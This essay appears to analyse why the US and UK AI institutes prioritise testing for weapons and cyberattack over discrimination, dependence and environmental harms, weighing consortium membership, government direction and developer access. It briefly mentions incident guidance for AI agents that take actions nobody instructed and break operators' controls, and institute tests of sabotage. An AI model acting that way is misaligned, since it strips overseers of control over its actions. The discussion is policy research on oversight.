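| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination | Never | Rarely |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems | Often | Often |
| Misinformation | False or one-sided answers | Rarely | Rarely |
| Malicious actors | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Often | Often |
| Malicious actors | Fraud and political manipulation | Never | Rarely |
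| Human-computer interaction | Dependence and mental health | Never | Rarely |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Job losses; market concentration; environmental damage | Never | Never |
| AI system safety | Loss of control | Rarely | Often |

The emphasis on weapons and cyberattack goes back to the institutes' early work. In late 2024, they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release for abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development. That November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the US institute's federal taskforce to test for national-security risks, including nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military ones. The US institute has rarely tested for one-sided answers, but its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models checked whether they repeated the Chinese government's claims.

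The US institute has recently published more guidance than tests on loss of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's rules or controls. The guide covers how developers can prepare for such incidents, but it doesn't measure how often a given model causes them. The UK institute has done more of this measurement, including tests of sabotage.

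The UK institute reported some early tests for biased output in February 2024 but has published little on the subject since. In December 2025 it reported a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or social contact. That figure shows that many people use AI this way, but not whether it harms them.

Experts' views of severity only partly match the institutes' choices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the MIT taxonomy's 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated that, if governments and companies took no further precautions, weapons and cyberattacks had a 21 per cent chance (plausible range 15 to 28 per cent) of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave the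 concentration of power and wealth an 18 per cent chance (12 to 25 per cent). The institutes constantly test for weapons and cyberattacks but never for concentration, although the experts gave the two similar estimates.

The percentages are opinions, and each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the estimate for the concentration of power came from people who study it. The scale also treats a $100 billion financial loss as equal to a million deaths, which makes economic harms look worse than a scale of deaths alone would. Even so, the survey is a reason to doubt that the institutes simply test whatever experts fear most.

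### Coverage outside the institutes

Other researchers have tended to study the harms that the institutes neglect. In 2024 Maribeth Rauh and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI. They found many tests for discrimination and false answers, but few tests of images, audio or video, and none for several social harms. They also found little attention to what happens when people use a model.

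Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, still lean that way. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared a set of them with the risks that matter under the EU's AI rules and found only five questions on models' autonomy and none on their ability to carry out AI research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as tests of risks that researchers already knew and understood, such as bias measured by changing the group a question mentions.

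A fixed list of harms can also hide problems from everyone who uses it. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that even a faster or more thorough attacker will miss a harm that the developers left out of the benchmark. English benchmarks missed harmful answers that one open-weight model gave to prompts in other languages, and adding more testers with the same list would not have helped.

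*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) is the most detailed review of social harms. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They considered joint evaluations by bodies such as the UK institute but excluded them because those evaluations covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

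Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias would contain a detailed test of bias, whereas a developer's report might leave the subject out and score zero. Outsiders still clearly do most of the published work on bias, but few academics have early access to closed models or permission to work with dangerous material, so an institute that concentrates on biological weapons could be filling a gap.

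### Undone science

In 2010, the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues called this kind of missing research "undone science". It is research that outsiders, often campaigners, say is needed but that nobody with the means carries out. In one of their cases, people living near petrochemical plants collected air samples in buckets when the smell was bad. Regulators' standards mostly concerned averages over long periods, so the residents had measurements of short peaks but no accepted way to show that those peaks were dangerous.

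A modern example might be deskilling, the loss of a person's own abilities through reliance on AI. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. They found none on deskilling and only two on addiction. The true amount of research is larger, because they searched only titles and abstracts and psychologists usually publish elsewhere, but these topics are still a tiny share of research in the field that builds the tests.

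Whether such research seems necessary depends partly on who is asked. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of harms from Reddit posts, with categories for addiction and severe mental health crises but none for the concentration of power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the concentration of power near the top for severity and ranked overreliance 20th. Overreliance rose to eighth when all the experts picked their three main concerns.

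A missing test may reflect somebody's interests, the difficulty of the work, or a sensible decision that the harm is minor or belongs to someone else. Three kinds of evidence help to separate interest from difficulty:

- whether the same organisation used to measure the harm and stopped;
- whether people with less at stake manage to measure it;
- whether the organisation takes on other work that is just as hard.

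Environmental reporting is the clearest case of a gap that difficulty can't fully explain. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, the two models from late 2021 both scored the maximum of 3 for reporting environmental costs, while the eleven from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The mix of developers changed, but reporting also declined within individual companies. One interviewee at a company said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms "don't want to make themselves look bad". Developers do face real obstacles, since a data centre's owner may refuse to tell them even where it is, but those that once published these figures had already dealt with much of the difficulty.

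Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and on data workers' conditions to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is more convincing for privacy. Measuring how much personal information a model has memorised is technically hard, but a company can find out how much it pays people to label violent images. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned this labour.

### Discrimination is easier to test than uplift

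An institute can neglect a harm that it could measure, such as discrimination. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 rental applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name. The model makes the same recommendation for both versions of 900 applications. In the other 100, it favours the typically white name 80 times and the typically Black name 20 times. If names made no difference, those 100 should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 80 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. The test needs no laboratory or volunteers, and anyone with ordinary access to the model can run it.

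Government bodies can test AI systems for bias, and can do so with companies' cooperation. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, most of which companies had submitted voluntarily. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias.

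In March 2026, eighteen campaign groups wrote to the US institute about automated tests. According to EPIC (2026), one of the groups, they wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements, and benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which led the letter, is a member of the consortium, so membership alone had not secured these changes.

A test that changes names doesn't show what a landlord would do with the model's recommendation, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found a significant gap between where researchers measure AI systems and where harm occurs. But the gap is larger in tests for biological weapons, because nobody can ethically let volunteers finish the weapon.

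Those tests are meant to measure uplift, the help that AI gives with a dangerous task. The US institute's draft guide to such tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, came out on 24 November 2026. ("SI" is the government's abbreviation for super intelligence.) The most direct tests compare people who use a model with people who don't, as Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 did. Researchers have to choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, recruit people like the attackers they fear, and watch them long enough to learn something.

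A 2025 laboratory study shows how hard it is to measure whether AI helps novices with tasks related to making a virus. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt such tasks over about eight weeks. Around 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with around 7 per cent of those without it, a difference of about one person in groups that size. Given the 7 per cent rate without AI, the study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if roughly 23 per cent of AI users had succeeded. To detect a doubling, it would have needed more than 600 people.

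The result was also hard to interpret. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Newer models gave correct advice more often. A reassuring study can therefore go out of date within months, whereas the name test takes an afternoon to repeat.

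The institutes test for uplift despite the difficulty because the harm could be enormous. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, risk teams at both institutes treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. That is a good reason to fund difficult research. But since the institutes are willing to do such research, difficulty can't be the main reason they leave out discrimination. They or their governments must have thought discrimination was less serious, someone else's job, or politically unwelcome.

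### Do companies avoid harms that cost them money?

Developers' own testing mostly contradicts the simplest charge against companies, that they steer attention away from harms that cost them money. Offensive and violent content drives customers away, and developers reported on it more consistently than on any other subject in Reuel and colleagues' review. Interviewees said that companies worried about their reputations. Chalkidis and Søgaard likewise found that leading developers' documents covered discrimination and hate speech throughout 2022 to 2025, and suggest that legal duties and the wish to keep users comfortable explain why.

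A more plausible charge is that companies neglect a harm when other people suffer it and fixing it would reduce sales. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Users' dependence on chatbots fits this charge. A chatbot that encouraged lonely users to log off might help them, but its developer would lose their business, and Chalkidis and Søgaard see no obvious economic incentive to build one. Environmental costs also fit, since the public bears much of the damage and a bad figure embarrasses the company.

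This version still fails for the dangers the institutes test most. Outsiders would suffer nearly all the harm from a biological attack, and safeguards make a model more expensive to run and less useful to honest biologists. Developers test for this danger anyway. They may fear a disaster that would ruin them, want to stay on good terms with security officials, or believe the danger is real.

Developers without a profit motive are not much better than companies at reporting social harms. In Reuel and colleagues' review, non-profit developers' reports scored 0.56 on average, the same as companies' reports, and government developers' reports scored 0.36. One interviewee thought non-profits lacked the resources to evaluate widely. The exception was environmental impact, where academic and non-profit developers had more than four times the odds of scoring higher than companies, as one would expect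 if commercial interest mattered most there.

Developers' formal safety policies cover many of the same risks as the institutes' tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most policies monitor two to four kinds of risk, from among cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and rarely explain what they leave out. OpenAI and Meta do give criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to undo. Slow or familiar harms are less likely to qualify. A gradual loss of skill is not sudden, and discrimination by an AI model may not count as new if older software already discriminated.

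The overlap in priorities is weak evidence of company influence on its own. The institutes could have copied these priorities from developers, or the developers could have taken them from governments. Institutes and developers also hire from the same small set of researchers, and the EU's code has a similar compulsory list. None of the coverage reviews shows a consortium member persuading NIST to drop a subject.

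### Does a focus on catastrophe suit developers?

Some critics think talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from harms they already cause. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, instead accused large companies of using fear of human extinction to win rules that would burden open-source competitors.

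Both arguments can be right, but they require different evidence. If the focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, more work on the former should mean less work on the latter. If large developers use that focus to hold back competitors, they should support strict rules on catastrophic risk, as long as smaller rivals find those rules harder to meet.

The record on regulation fits poorly with Ng's view, because a company that wanted to avoid rules would have been wiser to keep quiet about catastrophic dangers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made large developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it only cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. In Europe, the risks that the code requires companies to address include cyberattack and loss of control, and incidents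 of that kind prompted the Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies might still prefer that institutes research catastrophic risk, even while opposing laws about it. An institute with no power to regulate suits that preference, because it can study biological weapons in cooperation with developers, publish guidance and leave release decisions to them. A published finding that a model scores Black tenants lower could cause companies more trouble, because a tenant could immediately cite it in a lawsuit.

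Evidence for the distraction argument is thin. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it may not apply to an institute with a fixed budget, which can't spend the same money on both a biologist and a housing specialist.

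Researchers have also specialised in ways that have little to do with companies' preferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers concentrated on bias, fairness, labour and the environment, while only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk. An institute that recruits mainly AI safety researchers will probably measure what they know how to measure, even without advice from companies.

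### Leaving harms to other regulators

An institute can reasonably leave some harms to bodies that understand them better. Competition authorities measure market concentration from companies' sales, and statistical agencies track employment through surveys and payroll records. Testing a model would add little to either measurement. If a model can write legal briefs, lawyers might lose work, but how many do depends on prices, clients and the courts. A housing regulator also sees real complaints and can punish a landlord, while the US institute can only publish a guideline.

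This division of work only protects people if the other regulators do their part. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scored 684 federal documents on AI against the MIT taxonomy. For at least two of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains, about 95 per cent or more of the documents had no coverage. Counting documents understates protection, because a law against housing discrimination applies to software even if the law doesn't mention AI. Counting may also overstate protection, since a document can discuss a harm without funding anyone to measure it.

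Other regulators would also need tests they can use. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of a general framework to help organisations design their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A bank could use the framework to check a lending model for discrimination. But the bank would choose which harms to include, and it might have no more reason than a developer to look for one that could lead to a lawsuit.

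Dependence on chatbots is the hardest harm to assign to another body for testing. A researcher would need to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less. Developers hold the best usage records and profit when use increases. A health agency that understands the illness may lack access to those records, and an institute may employ few psychiatrists even if it understands the model. The institute could request the records under a testing agreement, but the developer could refuse.

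## What else could explain the institutes' priorities?

Government instructions explain the recent changes in the institutes' priorities better than consortium membership does. But companies may have influenced those instructions, and a developer can influence an institute directly by deciding which models it may test. Philanthropic funders and the staff's own expertise probably mattered most when the institutes first chose to focus on catastrophic risks.

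### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Ten days later, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK government (2025) said the institute would cover risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

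That looks like a minister removing a harm from the list, but the government denied that much had changed. In a written statement to Parliament, it said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Computer Weekly reported Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told DIGIT much the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* instead called the renaming a significant shift in the institute's mission.

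Both accounts are partly right. The institute had published little on bias since some early tests a year before the renaming, so Kyle probably confirmed a choice it had already made, although the criminal misuse team did add something new.

Britain has no consortium, so an industry majority in one can't explain either choice. But the press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so ministers were courting a developer at the time. Nobody has shown that Anthropic asked for the change of focus.

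### New instructions for the US institute

In the United States, the government changed the consortium's terms before it changed the institute's name. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills NIST wanted. In the agreement, NIST told members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" and dropped work on labelling AI-generated media.

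In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that kept "safety" in the institute's new name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged. By 3 June, the name no longer included the word. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described the institute as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI, so working closely with companies was part of its job.

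In July 2025, the Trump administration gave more specific instructions in its AI Action Plan. It told the institute to test advanced models for national-security risks in partnership with developers, and to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. About two months later, the institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in which it checked whether they repeated the party's positions.

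This is the best single piece of evidence for government direction, because the test matches the instruction so closely. It doesn't rule out company influence. OpenAI had called DeepSeek "state-controlled" in its comments on the plan that March, and American developers gain from a report that makes a Chinese competitor look bad. But if OpenAI did influence the test, it did so through the White House, not through a seat in the consortium.

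### Closer control from the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the US institute. It then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House forced the change four days into Burns's tenure, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. If so, Burns lost the job partly because of his tie to a leading developer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers choose who runs the institute. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

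The White House then restricted what the institute could say. On 5 May the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CNN's Gold reports in *It feels like early COVID* that the institute deleted the notice a few days later because the White House thought it would conflict with a coming executive order. The White House also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. In June, officials ordered it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

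During the pause, the institute still helped publish the assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST released the draft guide on uplift in November. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model and the guide covers methods, so neither was a report on an American developer's new model.

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in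 the article fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the institute more prominence and money.

These reports are good evidence that the White House affects what the US institute publishes. They are weaker evidence about which harms it tests, since it can run tests in secret. Being close to a head of government also doesn't always silence an institute. Jade Leung advises Britain's prime minister on AI, and in September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Yet the UK institute has kept publishing results that developers would not welcome.

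### Why a developer may not need a seat

By May 2026, five developers had testing agreements with the US institute: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The government therefore helped set the terms of access as well as the priorities.

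Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarises the May agreements, which let the institute test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The institute shares what it learns so that developers can improve their products voluntarily. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

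Developers can still refuse to give institutes access to their models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI chiefs at NIST and the National Security Agency, says that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Britain has the same problem, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

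A developer's power to refuse testing can affect which harms an institute measures. Suppose a developer values the institute's help and goodwill at 10 points. It rates the burden of each test, in staff time and bad publicity, at 3 points for cyberattack, 4 for biological weapons, and 6 for users' dependence on its chatbot. The first two tests total 7 points, so the developer agrees to them. All three total 13, so it would refuse, and the institute would lose access to the model. An institute that expects this will leave out the test of dependence. The developer doesn't have to lobby anyone or attend a meeting, so the consortium's documents would contain no evidence of its influence.

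A bank or a civil rights group in the consortium has no such power, because it has no model to withhold. Treating every company seat as equal therefore misses the largest difference between members. The two kinds of influence are also hard to separate, because all five developers with agreements belong to the consortium.

Developers' power to refuse is limited because they have reason to stay on good terms with the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. The institute doesn't have that power itself, however. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested one of the models days before the withdrawal, with little effect on the decision.

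Institutes also don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. If fear of losing access explained the missing tests, institutes should test these models for a wider range of harms, but they have done so only a little. The US institute checked DeepSeek's models for Chinese propaganda, but neither that evaluation nor the one of Kimi K3 tested for discrimination or dependence. Staff may have worried that using a test on a Chinese model would create pressure to use it on American ones, but a simpler explanation is that nobody had told them to measure either harm.

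Some companies influence testing by writing the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, a data company on the consortium's 2024 list, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first to come out of Scale's partnership with the US institute. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so a developer has a financial interest in the company that wrote the test. An outsider who looked only at the consortium's task groups would miss this connection, though it doesn't make the benchmark a bad one.

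Companies can also bypass the institute and appeal to more senior officials. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon has a seat in the consortium but apparently considered Bessent the better option.

### Rules reviewed in private

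On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework was supposed to define which models qualify, and developers would submit them up to 30 days before launch. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

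For anyone worried about company influence, this meeting matters more than the consortium's membership list. The companies could comment on rules for vetting their own products, and the public has no text to compare with their requests. In the consortium, a privacy group can at least attend a task group. The text could also be secret for security reasons, such as keeping a hostile government from learning what the tests cover. It isn't known whether the companies changed anything in the draft.

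The president then asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. monitoring of a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
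2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The institutes already tested for the risks named in the accord, so it can't have caused their priorities, though it may help to keep them in place.

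Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version in July, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. That month the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator, with industry input (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September the three companies were planning to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information.

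A Chinese summary of the plan, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that the organisers were discussing whether the new body should run tests that the US institute now runs. If it did, companies would choose what to measure as well as advise on it. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public wouldn't trust a body that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear" and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

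Hassabis expects companies to provide most of the plan's funding, but the industry is divided over it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The consortium's figures count Cohere, Meta and the three organisers as industry, so the 58 per cent share includes companies that seriously disagree about who should do the measuring.

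### Funders and a small research community

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risks from AI. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money reached several of the organisations that the institutes drew advice and staff from.

In December 2023, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about a planned award to the research organisation RAND for work on AI safety. They complained that NIST had explained too little about how it would choose recipients, and that research in the field often cited itself and lacked criticism from outside experts. Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process, and it does not appear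 to have announced the award.

Open Philanthropy could plausibly have influenced the institute's agenda through RAND and the executive order, because the consortium's first tasks came largely from that order. But the order was much broader than Open Philanthropy's interests. It covered discrimination, workers and privacy as well as biological weapons, so RAND can't have dictated it.

People also carried ideas between the institutes. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit research group. He advised the British taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. His views may help explain why two institutes with such different advisory arrangements began with such similar tests.

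It is hard to tell whether the money changed anyone's priorities, because a foundation gives grants to researchers who already share its concerns, just as a drug company hires doctors who already like its drug. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board, so some influence that looks philanthropic may be partly corporate, or the reverse. It is equally hard to tell whether funding shapes commentary on the institutes. Transformer, which argues for a stronger US institute, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

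Philanthropic networks probably helped set the starting agenda in both countries, but had less effect in the US after the government changed. If they still drove the US institute's choices, it should be testing often for loss of control, which the networks care about a great deal. It has published few such tests, while the UK institute has published many.

### What the staff know how to test

An institute with few people has to leave out most harms. The US institute has a staff of about 30, according to CNN, and roughly $15 million for the year, including a loan, according to Transformer. The UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, which is a simple reason it covers more harms. This difference doesn't explain why both institutes start with the same harms.

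Governments are better placed than others to run some tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Officials who work on nuclear or biological weapons can also recognise dangerous answers that university researchers are not cleared to judge. An institute that focuses on tests nobody else can run will therefore concentrate on national security, whoever its advisers are.

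Ease of measurement explains how the institutes test better than it explains which harms they test for. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, so an institute can repeat a cyber test on every new model at low cost. But ease of measurement doesn't explain why the institutes also run uplift studies, which are slow and expensive, or why they leave out discrimination, even though it is easy to test.

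An institute's priorities can also determine which experts it hires. British ministers announced a focus on crime and a criminal misuse team at the same time. The institute hired crime specialists because ministers wanted crime studied, although a visitor a year later might have concluded that it studied crime because it employed those specialists. When ministers give an institute only broad instructions, its staff's backgrounds probably have a good deal of influence on what it studies. The parliamentary committee's list of gaps in British policy begins with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

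### Which came first?

A cause has to come before its effect, so the table lists several changes in the institutes' work alongside events that came shortly before them and the state of the US consortium's membership.

| Change | Date | Earlier event | US consortium at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work on weapons and cyberattack begins | Late 2023 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | No members yet |
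| US institute tests unreleased models | Late 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Already formed |
| UK institute plans new work on crime | February 2025 | Ministers' decision to rename it | Not involved in Britain |
| NIST drops fairness from the consortium's terms | March 2025 | New president, January 2025 | No known change in members |
| US institute tests for Chinese propaganda | September 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No public activity |
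| US institute pauses reports on models | June 2026 | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Applications just reopened |

Five of the six changes followed a government decision, and the other followed a testing agreement. None followed a known change in the consortium's membership. The rows on fairness and Chinese propaganda are the strongest evidence of government influence, because the new work matches what the new government wanted and the consortium showed no public activity at the time.

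The table is biased toward government orders as an explanation, because governments now issue so many orders on AI that one will precede almost any change. It could also miss an effect of membership that built up over years and had no clear date. And a steady industry majority could have contributed to gaps that never closed.

The timing counts against consortium membership as the cause of the institutes' priorities, but companies could still have influenced those priorities through a government. In July 2023, seven developers agreed with the White House to have their models tested for risks such as biological and cyber threats. That was three months before Biden's order and seven months before the consortium had members. Either the companies or the government may have first proposed testing for those risks.

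### A study that could isolate membership

A researcher could start by comparing institutes with and without consortia. The international network of institutes had ten members when it first met in November 2024. The United States had a consortium, and South Korea set one up when it opened its institute that month. Every six months, the researcher would record how much of each institute's published testing goes to each harm, and how much each harm would cost companies to fix.

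If an industry majority steers an institute, the share of its tests that cover harms expensive for companies should fall more after its consortium begins work than it does at similar institutes without one. If the share falls from 20 to 10 per cent at the institute with a consortium and from 20 to 16 per cent at the others, the estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 6 percentage points. This comparison removes trends that affect all the institutes, such as a new kind of cyberattack. The researcher would also have to adjust for changes in government instructions, budgets and testing agreements. Membership should be measured by who attends, since a company that never sends anyone can't have much effect.

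Ten institutes are too few for a firm answer. Even if consortia had no effect, a single institute with a consortium would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest fall. If two institutes had consortia, the chance that they would show the two largest falls would be one in 45, because ten institutes form 45 possible pairs. That would be fairly good evidence, but only if the two were otherwise like the rest, and the US institute isn't. It tests companies based in its own country, under a government that has rewritten its instructions more than once.

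Matching submissions to final documents would give many more observations. The researcher would split each comment on a draft guide into separate requests, such as "raise the token limit" or "add a test for discrimination", and check which appear in the final version. A simple count of successes would mislead, because companies and campaigners ask for different things. If an institute accepted half of all technical corrections and a tenth of all requests to cover a new harm, whoever sent them, it would seem to favor companies if they sent mostly corrections and campaigners mostly asked for new harms to be covered.

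| Sender | Technical corrections | Requests for new harms | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Campaign groups | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

Companies succeed more than twice as often in this example, although the institute treats both groups the same. The researcher should therefore compare requests of the same kind. Outside experts could also rate the merit of each request without knowing who sent it. If companies still did better with requests of equal merit, that would suggest favouritism.

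To separate the effect of membership from the effects of an applicant's size and skill, a researcher could use the consortium's waiting list, since NIST promised to choose among complete applications in order of arrival. If it kept to that rule and stopped at some point, applicants just before the cut-off would closely resemble those just after it. Comparing how often NIST adopted the two groups' later suggestions would show how much membership increases influence. It would not show what happens when companies hold 58 per cent of the seats instead of 30. To test that, NIST could ask two panels, one with a company majority and one without, to rank the same list of gaps in evaluation science separately.

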